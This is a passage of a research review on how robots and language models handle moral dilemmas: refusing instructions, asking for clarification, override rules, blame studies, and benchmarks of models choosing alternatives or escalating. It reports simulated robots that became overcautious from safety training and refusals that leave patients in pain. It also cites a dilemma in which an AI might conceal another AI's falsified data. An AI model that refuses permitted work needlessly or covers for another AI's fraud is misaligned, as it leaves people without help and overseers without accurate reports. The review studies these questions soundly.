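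Acting on the only permissible reading is the riskiest of the three responses, because a permissible action may not be what the person wanted. If a patient asks for "the pills" and a rule forbids the robot to fetch one of two bottles, the robot would bring the other, which may be the wrong medicine. Jackson and Williams chose this design because asking for confirmation would slow down people who mean well, but they accept that a robot should confirm first where a wrong guess could do serious damage. They also doubt that the robot should assume the one permissible reading is right when it has rejected dozens of others. An instruction like "Take the thing to the place" may have too many readings for the robot to simulate.

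They then showed 80 people a video of a person telling a robot to steal a cash box. Viewers thought it more appropriate for the robot to refuse than to ask which cash box to steal. However, as Jackson and Williams (2022) point out, the video in which the robot asked this question ended before the robot would have refused, so the complete conversation might have made a better impression.

### Asking when principles disagree

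A robot might also ask because its own ethical principles conflict. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe a software library for evaluating each action by several principles. They suggest that when the principles conflict, a robot can hesitate and ask people what they think is right. The library runs on Immanuel, the robot that discusses moral dilemmas with people.

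The program reaches conflicting verdicts on lying to Mr Smith. The utilitarian principle requires the lie, but the principle of double effect forbids it, because that principle allows harm only as a side effect and the robot would be using Mr Smith's false belief as a means of improving his health. Lindner and colleagues don't demonstrate a robot that responds to these conflicting verdicts by asking.

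Agreement between the principles is a poor reason for a robot not to ask. In another of their examples, an overloaded boat is sinking. Throwing the biggest person overboard would save the other three, and that person will drown anyway if the boat sinks. All three principles that they apply permit this, so a robot that asked only when its principles disagreed would throw the person overboard without asking. It would also be relying on a hand-built model that includes only two options and omits throwing out the luggage.

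### Five tests for an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five tests that an instruction should pass before a robot accepts it:

1. **Knowledge:** does the robot know how to do it?
2. **Capacity:** is the robot physically able to do it?
3. **Goal priority and timing:** can the robot do it right now?
4. **Social role and obligation:** does the robot's role oblige it to do it?
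5. **Normative permissibility:** would doing it break any norm?

The first three are uncontroversial, since nobody expects a robot to do what it can't. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues explain why these three are not enough. A contractor asks a robot for one more floor plank, and the robot rips one off the neighbour's fence. The robot knows how to get a plank and has the ability and time to do it, but the contractor's request doesn't entitle it to take the neighbour's property.

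In Briggs and Scheutz's program, the last two tests come down to one rule:

obligated(*X*) and not permitted(not *X*) ⇒ the robot adopts *X* as a goal

A request from the robot's supervisor normally obliges the robot to do what was asked. But if the requested action might harm anyone, including the robot, the robot is permitted not to do it, so it doesn't adopt the goal.

In a demonstration of the program, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, stands at the edge of a surface. A person tells it to walk forward. Its sonar detects no support ahead, so it refuses and explains why. The person repeats the instruction, and the robot objects that it is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot accepts this and walks forward the next time the person tells it to.

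Because the robot gave a reason, the person could suggest a third option, which was to walk forward with someone there to catch it. Briggs and colleagues imagine a similar ending for Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*. In the original, a robot called Speedy gets stuck between an order to fetch selenium and the rule that it must protect itself. In their version, Speedy objects at the start that there is volcanic activity at the site, and the engineer tells it where else to find selenium. Declining can therefore be a way to find another option, if someone is there to hear the reason and knows something the robot doesn't.

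The Nao's acceptance of the promise is less reassuring, because the published rules don't check whether the person can catch the robot or intends to. A false promise would presumably have worked just as well.

The safety rule also covers only the harm that acting might cause. If the designers told the medication robot that a painkiller might have side effects, the rule would let the robot refuse to give it, however much pain the patient was in. Briggs and Scheutz wrote the rule for a demonstration and didn't offer it as a complete account of safety, but a care robot would need a rule that also covers the harm that refusing might cause.

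The order of the tests is also a problem. The program first checks whether the robot knows how to do the task, and if it doesn't, the program gives that as the reason and stops. A robot that can't pick locks would tell a burglar only that it doesn't know how, without mentioning that burglary is wrong. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked 97 people how a robot should refuse instructions that were both wrong and difficult, such as throwing hot coffee at someone who was asleep. Of their 291 choices, 258 were for a refusal that included the moral reason, and only 13 were for one that mentioned just the difficulty. The program would therefore do better to run the moral test even when the instruction has already failed a practical one.

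### Refusals that a user may override

The Nao's user got it to reverse its refusal by giving it new information. A user might also want to overrule a refusal without disputing the facts. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) discuss when that should be possible in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a position paper for which they have not built a system. They argue that a machine should always give reasons for refusing, and that people should sometimes be able to overrule it. They also argue that the machine needs a way to determine when to consider refusing, because examining every instruction would waste time.

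In their scheme, the machine checks whether a task is feasible, safe, consistent with norms and efficient. The reason for refusing determines whether the user may override it:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
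| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a robot's refusal, the user must show that they have the authority to do so and agree to be liable. If the robot refused because the instruction would break a norm, the user must also discuss the matter with the robot first and understand that it will break the norm. In one example, a passenger who needs to get to a hospital forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The passenger would then be liable, whether or not that is fair in an emergency.

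Slavkovik and colleagues reason that users can accept risks for themselves but not for nearby workers, who can't consent in the same way. This principle is sensible, but the table doesn't apply it consistently. In another example, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. The table allows the user to override this refusal, although the recipients haven't consented either. If the assistant described the same harm as a danger to other people, the user could not override the refusal.

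The table also conflicts with their discussion of a robot guide dog. Its blind owner tells it to cross the road, but it refuses because a driver is running a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues say that the owner should not be able to overrule it, but in the table, users can overrule refusals that protect their own safety. The discussion seems right, because the owner can't see the car and there is no time to explain.

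### When refusing breaks a duty

The table classifies refusals by what would go wrong if the machine obeyed. In a dilemma, something also goes wrong if it refuses.

Suppose the medication robot refuses to give the painkiller because it has no permission. The user may override this refusal because it rests on a norm, but the table doesn't specify who the user is. If the user is the patient, any patient who wants a drug can get it by accepting liability, and the supervisor's rule protects nobody. If the user is the supervisor, the override is useless because the robot can't reach the supervisor. Slavkovik and colleagues require the user to have authority, which points to the supervisor, so the override wouldn't relieve the patient's pain.

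The strict "no" for risks to other people can be worse. Suppose a robot arm has pinned a worker against a wall, and the only quick way to free them is a movement that might bruise a second worker. The robot refuses because the movement is unsafe for people nearby. Under the table's rules, the operator can't override this refusal, even if the second worker accepts the risk and the first will otherwise die.

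It makes sense that nobody can override a refusal when the task is impossible, but the robot may still have a duty to do something else. For example, a robot that is too low on battery to bring a patient a drug may have enough power to call for help.

Slavkovik and colleagues compare obeying with refusing in one example, in which a nurse robot refuses to fetch a patient a glass of water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. They also say that a machine has to weigh its priorities according to the situation. Their scheme could do this by running the same checks on the refusal as on the instruction, and letting the machine refuse only if refusing comes out better. Scheutz and Malle's moral reasoner can already make an exception when not acting would be worse, but it does so without involving a person.

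### Tests with people and simulated users

Briggs and Scheutz said their program needed more systematic tests, including trials in which people instruct the robot in person. Later studies with people have mostly measured their reactions to a refusal, not whether the robot was right to refuse.

An earlier experiment, which Briggs and colleagues review, did involve real users and a real robot. Participants told a Nao to knock down towers of cans, and it protested when they chose the red tower, which they had just seen the robot finish building. Between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot had used up its limited number of refusals, which shows that a robot's protest can dissuade people. But a human operator controlled the robot, which did no moral reasoning, so the experiment did not test whether a program can tell when to protest.

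In *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation*, 38 people played an interactive firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to give them immediate help. Trust initially fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but recovered better when the robot gave an explanation. This is a reason for robots to explain their refusals, though a robot could also explain a bad refusal convincingly.

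Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, come closer to testing the decision itself, but with simulated users. They trained simulated robots to choose between obeying, refusing in one of four ways, asking for clarification and proposing a safer alternative. One training method eliminated unsafe obedience by preventing the robots from obeying when the risk was high. They also found that safety training tended to make the robots overcautious. In their simulation, however, only obeying a risky command can cause a safety violation. Refusing can reduce trust and delay the task, but it can't injure anyone, so a robot trained this way would not learn that leaving a patient in pain does harm.

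Guide dogs disobey commands that would put their owners in danger, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. *See Spot Guide* (2024) compares a guide dog's skills with those of a four-legged Spot robot, and lists intelligent disobedience as only "possible" for the robot. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically. In its model, the robot's best strategy prevents harm even when there is no safe route to the goal. However, the model assumes that hazards never change, so it doesn't cover cases such as a driver running a red light. The game has not yet been tested in user studies.

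## How people judge robots that avoid the choice

Most experiments on how people judge robots in moral dilemmas give the robot two options and ask observers what they think of its choice. A few include a robot that proposes another option, talks to the person affected, or hesitates. Depending on the study, the researchers measured preference, trust or blame, and results on one measure don't always match results on the others.

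### Four answers to one dilemma

Lindner and colleagues, who added the reminder about the grandchildren to Mr Smith's case, also tested how people react to such creative answers. They recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of three dilemmas. In the Coal Dilemma, a robot in a mine sees a runaway train that will kill four miners unless the robot switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. The Lying Dilemma is Mr Smith's case. In the Child Dilemma, a robot is babysitting a ten-year-old who wants to watch a film rated for twelve and over, which all the other children have seen but the parent has forbidden.

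Each participant then watched four videos in which the robot Immanuel answered the same dilemma in different ways. The utilitarian answer went for the best outcome and the deontological answer kept to the rules. According to the fatalistic answer, the robot might as well do anything, because no option is permissible. The creative answer proposed a way out that the story had not mentioned. These are the numbers of people who preferred each answer:

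| Answer | Coal Dilemma | Lying Dilemma | Child Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalistic | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| Deontological | 4 | 9 | 31 |
| Creative | 39 (60.9%) | 57 (78.1%) | 19 (30.2%) |

In the Child Dilemma, the deontological answer was the most popular, with 49.2%. Lindner and colleagues had predicted this pattern from an earlier study, in which people seemed unsure about the first two dilemmas but not the third.

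In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018), 30 students discussed four dilemmas in person with Immanuel, a robot that an experimenter secretly operated. Twenty-eight wanted the babysitting robot to obey the parent. On a scale up to 100, the median blame was 0 for a robot that obeyed and 80 for one that allowed the film. The students split 16 to 14 in favour of lying to Mr Smith. They were less divided over the Coal Dilemma, where 24 wanted the robot to save the four miners, though the blame they gave it did not differ reliably between the two choices.

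People seem to welcome a third option most when both original options look bad. In the Child Dilemma, most people already had an acceptable answer, so they didn't think the babysitter needed a creative solution.

Some of the students looked for further options themselves, although the stories offered only two. Five times, a student suggested finding another way to motivate Mr Smith, and twice a student suggested contacting the parent.

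### What liking an answer shows

People did not always agree with the robot they liked most. In the Child Dilemma, 27 people found the creative robot the most appealing of the four, but only 19 preferred its answer, so at least eight of the 27 preferred another robot's answer. The gap was larger when people chose which robot best fitted the word "companion". Of the 63 people in this group, 39 chose the utilitarian robot, but only 11 preferred its answer, which was to allow the film. Allowing the film apparently made it seem like good company. For "advisor", people most often chose the robot that kept to the rules.

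The comparison also favours the creative answer, because participants saw it next to answers in which a miner dies or the robot lies to a sick man, and they never found out whether the creative plan worked. Even so, 25 of the 64 people in the Coal Dilemma preferred a different answer.

Lindner and colleagues found that people like to hear a robot propose a third option. They did not ask about blame, and their results don't show how people would judge a robot that tried a third option and failed while four miners were on the train.

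Lindner and colleagues raise the objection that someone who gives a creative answer avoids the original problem by making up a new one. The objection holds if the problem is whether a robot may kill one person to save four, as in philosophers' trolley cases. But the study asked which solution people preferred for a robot in that situation, and a better plan is a relevant answer to that question if the robot could carry it out.

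Of the 200 participants, 115 preferred the creative answer and only 14 preferred the fatalistic one. Both answers avoid choosing between the two options on moral grounds, so the difference is evidence that people don't simply like a robot that gets out of choosing. Presumably the prospect of a better outcome attracted them to the creative answer.

The objection is more serious when the better plan cannot succeed, because the four miners then die just as they would if the robot had done nothing. Researchers could test how much this matters by having the creative robot also say what it would do if its plan failed. People who wanted an answer to the original question would then get one, and the researchers could see whether people still preferred the creative robot.

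### Talking to someone at the elevator

In a smaller study of a more everyday situation, talking was the favourite option only when the robot had a good reason to talk. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a pilot survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that involves the public in decisions about robot design. In the survey's scenario, a robot delivering mail needs an elevator that it can't share with a person. It can let the person go first, do nothing, tell the person to get out, or explain that its delivery is urgent and ask whether the person is in a hurry.

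Eight people ranked these four behaviours in twelve versions of the story. The person was carrying nothing, carrying heavy things or using a wheelchair, and was either waiting for the elevator or already in it. The mail was either urgent or not.

When the mail was urgent, respondents rated talking to the person as the most appropriate behaviour and doing nothing as the least appropriate, whoever the person was. When it was not urgent, they wanted the robot to give way and thought refusing to do so was the worst thing it could do. The researchers then used the rankings to train a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms, to choose the favoured behaviour in each situation.

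The answers make sense in terms of the value of information. If the mail can wait, the robot should give way whatever the person says, so it has no reason to ask. If the mail is urgent, the right choice depends on whether the person is in a hurry too, and only the person knows that. Doing nothing is worse than giving way because the robot delays its delivery without telling the person that the elevator is free.

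Eight respondents are far too few to establish what people in general think. A wrong decision about an elevator also wastes a few minutes at most, and there was time for a conversation. The survey gives reason to expect that people will accept a robot's questions in minor conflicts, but in the coal mine the robot can't question the single miner, who is wearing a headset and wouldn't hear it.

### Blame for standing by

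When a robot can't find another option in time, delaying or declining often means letting events take their course. Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues have studied how people judge this since 2015, when *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* compared judgements of humans and robots in the same dilemma. The study used the coal mine story, with either a repairman or a "state-of-the-art repair robot" at the switch.

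These experiments separate two kinds of moral judgement. Before participants learn what the agent does, researchers can ask them whether switching the train is permissible, which is a judgement about norms. Afterwards, they ask how much blame the agent deserves. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) explain in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* that blame also depends on whether the agent acted intentionally, whether it could have prevented the harm, and what its reasons were. People may therefore hold a robot and a human to the same norm and still blame them differently for breaking it.

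Participants rated blame on a slider, with higher numbers meaning more blame. The last two rows below are for a robot shown with a mechanical appearance.

| Experiment | Human acts | Robot acts | Human stands by | Robot stands by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |
| Malle and Scheutz, experiment 1 | 47.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
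| Malle and Scheutz, experiment 3 | 49.9 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 38.7 |

The Malle and Scheutz figures in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* come from American online samples. In every row, people blamed the robot more than the human for not intervening. In Komatsu and colleagues' experiments, the difference was eight or nine points, but it was about 17 points among people who thought the agent was permitted to intervene and then learned that it had not.

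As the table shows, people blamed the robot more for acting than for standing by in both of Komatsu and colleagues' experiments. In the second experiment, the agent could save the four miners only by opening a chute, which would drop a fifth miner to his death. The robot received 42.4 points of blame for acting and 23.7 for standing by. A robot that declined to open the chute would get more blame than a human who declined, but much less than a robot that opened it.

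One proposed explanation is that people find it easier to imagine themselves in a human's position than in a robot's. They can see why a repairman might be unable to bring himself to kill someone, and partly excuse him for it, but they find it harder to imagine a robot having such a reason. If this is right, people might blame a robot less for standing by when it explains what it tried first, but none of these experiments included a robot that did this.

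Many people also refuse to blame a robot at all, often because they think it only follows its programming. Among participants who read about a robot in Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, 18.7% of the Japanese and 25.1% of the Americans rejected it as a target of moral judgement. Komatsu and colleagues left these people out of the averages, which therefore describe only participants who were willing to judge a robot morally.

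*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people on a rescue in which the agent had to save somebody. People judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim of an accident than when it rescued the two people who had caused the accident. Earlier research had found that people expect robots to save the greater number, but specifically when the alternative was to do nothing. The apparent preference for utilitarian robots may therefore be partly a preference for robots that act.

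### The robot's appearance

Malle and Scheutz wanted to know what kind of robot people had in mind when they read these stories. In their first experiment, 633 people read the coal mine story next to a drawing of a human, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. The text was the same for both robots. People blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for standing by than for switching the train. They blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points less for standing by, and they also blamed the human less for standing by.

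The finding is intriguing but not very secure. The direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant, and the difference between the human and the mechanical robot vanished when participants read about directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it to the side track. A second experiment, with 941 people, did not replicate the result, and participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting. In a third, with 423 people and the chute story, the pattern reappeared for the mechanical robot, but only as a trend. Malle and Scheutz acknowledge the failed replication but think the effect is real, though small.

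In a University of Helsinki study described in Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, people thought a moral decision was less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did. But Malle and Scheutz's participants judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human. Appearance probably matters, but designers can't yet predict how a particular face would change people's reactions to a robot that stands by.

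### Robots that only give advice

A robot can leave the decision to a person and still influence it. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021), a repairman at the switch in the coal mine asks an assistant for advice. The assistant is either a human or a mechanical-looking robot, and advises him either to switch the train or not to.

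They recruited 555 people, but 38.9% of those who read about the robot rejected it as a target of blame. After further exclusions, between 71 and 77 people remained in each of the four groups. On a scale from 0 to 10, they blamed the assistants as follows:

| Advice | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the train | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Do not switch it | 3.39 | 5.26 |

There was very strong evidence that people blamed the robot more than the human for advising the repairman not to switch the train, but inconclusive evidence that they blamed the robot more for this advice than for the opposite advice. People also trusted both kinds of assistant less when the advice was to leave the train alone.

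A robot that only gives advice can still be blamed when someone else pulls the lever. But Starr and colleagues tested only two pieces of advice, and both accepted the story's two options. They did not test an assistant that said it didn't know, or one that suggested shouting to the miner first. They also point out that designers may do better to choose advice for its likely consequences than for how little blame it attracts. The same applies to every way of escaping a dilemma.

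### Hesitating, asking and refusing

A pilot study by Stellmach and Lindner, *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, comes closest to an experiment on a robot that takes its time. They showed 80 people a video in which the robot Immanuel considers pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five others. In both versions Immanuel says that it would push him. It answers without hesitation in one, while in the other it says "hm" and "probably", looks around a lot, speaks more slowly and pauses for longer.

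Across all 80 people, the hesitant robot did not get significantly more blame than the confident one. Stellmach and Lindner then excluded those who already knew about trolley problems, because they might have made up their minds before the robot spoke. Among the other 53, median blame on a five-point scale was 5 for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the confident one. This result needs further testing, because it appeared only after they had split a small sample.

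Even if the hesitant robot did get more blame, the reason is unclear. People may have taken the pauses as a sign that the robot had thought carefully, which would make the killing look more deliberate. In an article with the same title, Stellmach and Lindner (2019) report a second experiment suggesting that people blamed the hesitant robot more because it seemed more human. In any case, Immanuel hesitated and then chose something that 66 of the 80 participants said they would not do; it wasn't looking for another option.

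More recent studies cover asking and refusing, but mostly outside moral dilemmas. Kuzmenko and Shvai, whose simulated robots became overcautious, also had 54 people, mostly young Ukrainians, read ten short stories in which someone gives a robot a risky instruction. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused out of concern for people's safety, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly. Offering an alternative barely raised trust, though people judged those refusals the safest. Refusing injures nobody in these stories or in the simulation, and the participants did not rate a robot that asked for clarification.

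Interviews with people who met robots in the street suggest that asking for help can raise or lower trust. Some bystanders in *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) trusted a robot more when it shared its uncertainty, and two of them liked having some control over it. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), six participants doubted the usefulness of a service robot that needed human help, and one said that needing help made the robot seem untrustworthy. Another had assumed that the robot could do everything itself and didn't realise that it was asking for help. None of these robots faced a moral conflict, where people might be more or less willing to have a machine consult them.

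### Blame for time spent searching

Kasenberg and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by calling for experiments on how people blame humans and robots for exploring further options in a quasi-dilemma, compared with acting on the options they already know. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

Research on chatbots doesn't clearly predict how people will judge a robot that delays. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) review earlier studies in which people thought an algorithm's predictions were less accurate when they were slow, and another in which people found a chatbot's answers less thoughtful after a two-second wait than after nine or twenty seconds. Their own data come partly from 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Answers that took longer to appear did not win detectably more votes.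 Doubling the wait for the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. People may therefore give a robot no credit for thinking longer and still mind the wait, though waiting for a chatbot's answer is rather different from waiting for a robot to act when lives are at stake.

It would not be hard to test directly whether searching for another option changes how much people blame a robot. Researchers could use Kasenberg and colleagues' train scenario to compare a robot that throws the switch at once with one that spends eight of its ten seconds searching, finds nothing and then throws it. Both robots kill one worker, so any difference in blame would be due to the search. People should blame the searching robot more if they think deliberation makes the harm more intentional, and less if they see the search as an effort to spare the worker.

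The researchers would also have to vary whether participants learn that the cab contained a working emergency brake. Since blame depends partly on whether the agent could have prevented the harm, learning about the brake should greatly increase blame for the robot that never looked. It might also increase blame for the robot that looked and missed it. A third version, in which the robot is still searching when the train passes the junction, would show how much people blame it for looking too long.

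## What people and language models choose when given a way out

People who have to settle a dilemma themselves, instead of judging a robot that does so, may answer differently when they have more options. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors in military ethics, points out that the usual yes-or-no format hides the finer trade-offs people might make. A few experiments have added options, and people often choose them.

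### Adding options to familiar dilemmas

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. If it uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it also bombs civilians, the enemy will surrender sooner. In millions,

soldiers who die = 6 − 1.5 × civilians killed

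up to a maximum of 4 million civilians, when almost no soldiers die. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible should choose to kill all 4 million. Someone who thinks it is wrong to harm bystanders should choose to kill none and accept 6 million deaths. But there are also choices in between. For example, killing 2 million civilians leaves 3 million soldiers dead, which makes 5 million deaths in total.

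Participants answered 21 versions of this question with different numbers. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71% of the 1,745 participants chose an intermediate solution in at least one condition. That is a fairly low threshold with so many versions, but Guzmán and colleagues also found that people's answers met a standard of consistency from economics, which roughly requires that a single ranking of outcomes could explain all of a person's choices.

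Guzmán and colleagues took this as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, in which an emotional alarm makes harming bystanders feel forbidden, while people use slower reasoning to count lives. They argued that nobody could balance the two if the prohibition is non-negotiable. Greene replied that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory still can't explain compromises as consistent as these. Both sides accept that people make compromises, which a trolley problem doesn't let them do.

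However, a compromise does not necessarily resolve a dilemma. Killing 2 million civilians breaks the norm against harming bystanders and also fails to save as many lives as possible. It is another lesser violation, which a shorter list of options would have left out. Compromises also work only for norms that can be broken by degrees. If the medication robot gave half a dose without permission, it would relieve some of the pain but still fully break the rule about permission.

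An added option can also change how people see the original ones. According to Choi and colleagues, *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* (Di Nucci, 2013) gave people the option of sacrificing themselves to save the five. People then became much less willing to intervene in the standard case, where they can save the five only by sacrificing someone else. Perhaps people who would not give up their own life find it harder to justify giving up a stranger's.

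In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided online whom a driverless car should kill when it could not save everyone. Their answers suggested that they wanted cars to favour some people over others, such as the young over the old. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, let people answer instead that the car should treat everyone equally, and most of them did. This answer means the car's designers don't have to rank people by age or status, but the car still needs a way to choose whom to hit, or a way to stop.

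### Two alternatives for every dilemma

Choi and colleagues tested how people and language models respond to added options. They collected 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and the rest on stories in which an AI system has to choose. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second type in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* An AI that monitors a medical laboratory discovers that another AI has falsified data to get a drug into clinical trials sooner. The monitoring AI can report this or conceal it to protect sick children who depend on the drug.

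Each dilemma came with two alternatives to the original options. One was a compromise, which keeps at least one main aim of each original option and includes a definite rule for trading them off. The other was a reframed alternative, which brings in a new principle, another person affected, or a different time frame or institution. In the laboratory, a compromise might be to report the fraud but recommend that the children keep the drug until a doctor has reviewed each case. A reframed alternative might be to have another laboratory repeat the experiment. (Both examples are invented.)

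People with graduate-level education wrote the alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people then chose among the four options in each dilemma, and Choi and colleagues counted the majority choice. Fifteen language models made the same choices. The table shows how often they picked either of the two alternatives:

| Who chose | Alternatives written by people | Alternatives written by GPT-5 |
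|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.4% | 66.4% |

Two of the four options were alternatives, so random choice would pick an alternative 50% of the time. People therefore preferred the alternatives, but only modestly. Their preference was weaker than in Lindner and colleagues' study, where most people preferred the creative answer even though it was only one of four. The models chose the human-written alternatives less often than chance.

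The models' choices also depended on the instructions. In the main prompt, Choi and colleagues told the models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and likely to help resolve the conflict. The last criterion strongly favours compromises. When twelve of the models were given a neutral prompt instead, the average rate at which they chose alternatives fell from 58% to 49%, which is about what random choice would give. The experiment therefore does not show that language models have a general preference for a way out.

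All fifteen models chose GPT-5's alternatives more often than the human-written ones, with gaps ranging from 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 52 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Choi and colleagues caution that the two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, which might explain the gap. But if GPT-5 had simply been given dilemmas that were easier to escape, people should have chosen its alternatives more often too, and they hardly did. Something in GPT-5's wording probably made models, but not people, more likely to choose its alternatives.

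If a robot uses one language model to propose options and another to check them, and both tend to rate the same kind of writing highly, the second may approve a proposal because it is well phrased. A person reviewing the proposals would be a more independent check if the pattern holds for newer models. The models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are at least a generation old.

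The choices also varied with the subject. In the dilemmas based on films, people and models rarely chose either alternative when the conflict was about safety and security. Choi and colleagues think people want a more decisive answer when somebody's safety is at stake. There were few dilemmas of this kind, but they are the ones most like the coal mine and the broken glass. Results from conflicts about honesty or privacy may not apply to a robot that can injure people.

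### Attractive alternatives and feasible ones

Choi and colleagues also compared the quality of alternatives written by people and by three models for the same dilemmas. Evaluators looked at the alternatives in pairs and chose the better one, both overall and for feasibility. These are the average percentages of comparisons that each source won, so 50% is average:

| Written by | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
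|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

The models' alternatives won easily overall, but the most popular ones were not the most feasible. GPT-5's reframed alternatives won 68% of comparisons overall but only 44% of those on feasibility, where they did hardly better than alternatives written by people.

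In a separate assessment, experts scored the alternatives on a checklist. Of the five items on the quality of reframed alternatives, each of the three models scored lowest on whether the people involved would cooperate. Many of the third options in earlier examples are also weakest on this point. Amy's plan works only if the druggist changes his mind, and the reminder about the grandchildren works only if Mr Smith gets out of his chair.

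The human writers were a fairly weak comparison. They had about two hours to work through at least 15 dilemmas, or about eight minutes each at most, and had to write both alternatives in English without help. People who know a hospital or a factory well would probably do better on dilemmas set in those places, especially on feasibility. But eight minutes is far more than a robot has in most emergencies, and a model can produce several suggestions in that time.

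Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the alternatives, and say that high scores show good writing on the benchmark, not that a proposal would solve a moral problem. This is a large gap, because a third option that breaks no norm as described but fails when tried may leave the robot with less time and the same two bad choices.

We also can't use the dataset to estimate how often a dilemma has a way out. The human writers could skip dilemmas they found intractable, and Choi and colleagues kept only completed answers. The alternatives only had to reduce the conflict, not remove it. Kasenberg and colleagues' argument therefore still lacks the estimate it needs of how often a better option exists.

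### Comply, deviate or escalate

Passing the decision to someone else is another way out, and it takes less imagination. Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, tested how often people and language models do this. Their benchmark has 1,200 short stories about employees in hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. In each story, a business goal conflicts with a company norm. The employee can comply with the norm, deviate from it to pursue the goal, or escalate the matter to a superior.

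In one story, a large customer will cancel its subscription unless the company adds a feature. Company policy forbids custom features, to be fair to all customers. The story has a basic version and five others that each add a reason to break the rule. For example, the customer may threaten a negative publicity campaign, an executive may privately tell the employee to make an exception, or the employee may lose a bonus if the customer leaves.

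Seven people with work experience answered each story. In the basic versions they complied 71.8% of the time, deviated 10.9% of the time and escalated the remaining 17.3%. Under pressure, compliance fell to between 42% and 52%, and people both deviated and escalated more. They deviated most, 33.4% of the time, when somebody with influence encouraged them to.

The models fell into three groups in the basic versions. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss, all from OpenAI, behaved much like people, complying 65–71% of the time. Three small open models, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4, deviated 68–76% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini escalated in 79.8% of cases. GPT-5 escalated in 31.3% of the basic cases and in 54–72% under pressure.

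When offered a personal bonus, people deviated 20.1% of the time, about twice as often as without pressure, while GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss deviated only 0.6–4.0% of the time. Kawarada and colleagues attribute the models' low rates to training that discourages self-serving behaviour. That may be right, but the models would never have received the bonus, which also makes it easier to turn down.

### When escalating is prudent

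Under the formal rules for deferring, escalating is prudent when the superior's better judgement or authority is worth the delay. The employee in the story about the custom feature probably has no authority to waive the policy, so if they think an exception is justified, they should ask for one before promising the customer anything.

On this view, it seems largely reasonable that GPT-5 escalates more often under pressure. A manager would want to know about a threat from a large customer. When an executive privately authorises an exception, a formal request also puts the instruction on record. GPT-4.1 gave this kind of reason in a similar case about hiring, where it cited accountability and fairness to the other candidates and requested an organisational decision.

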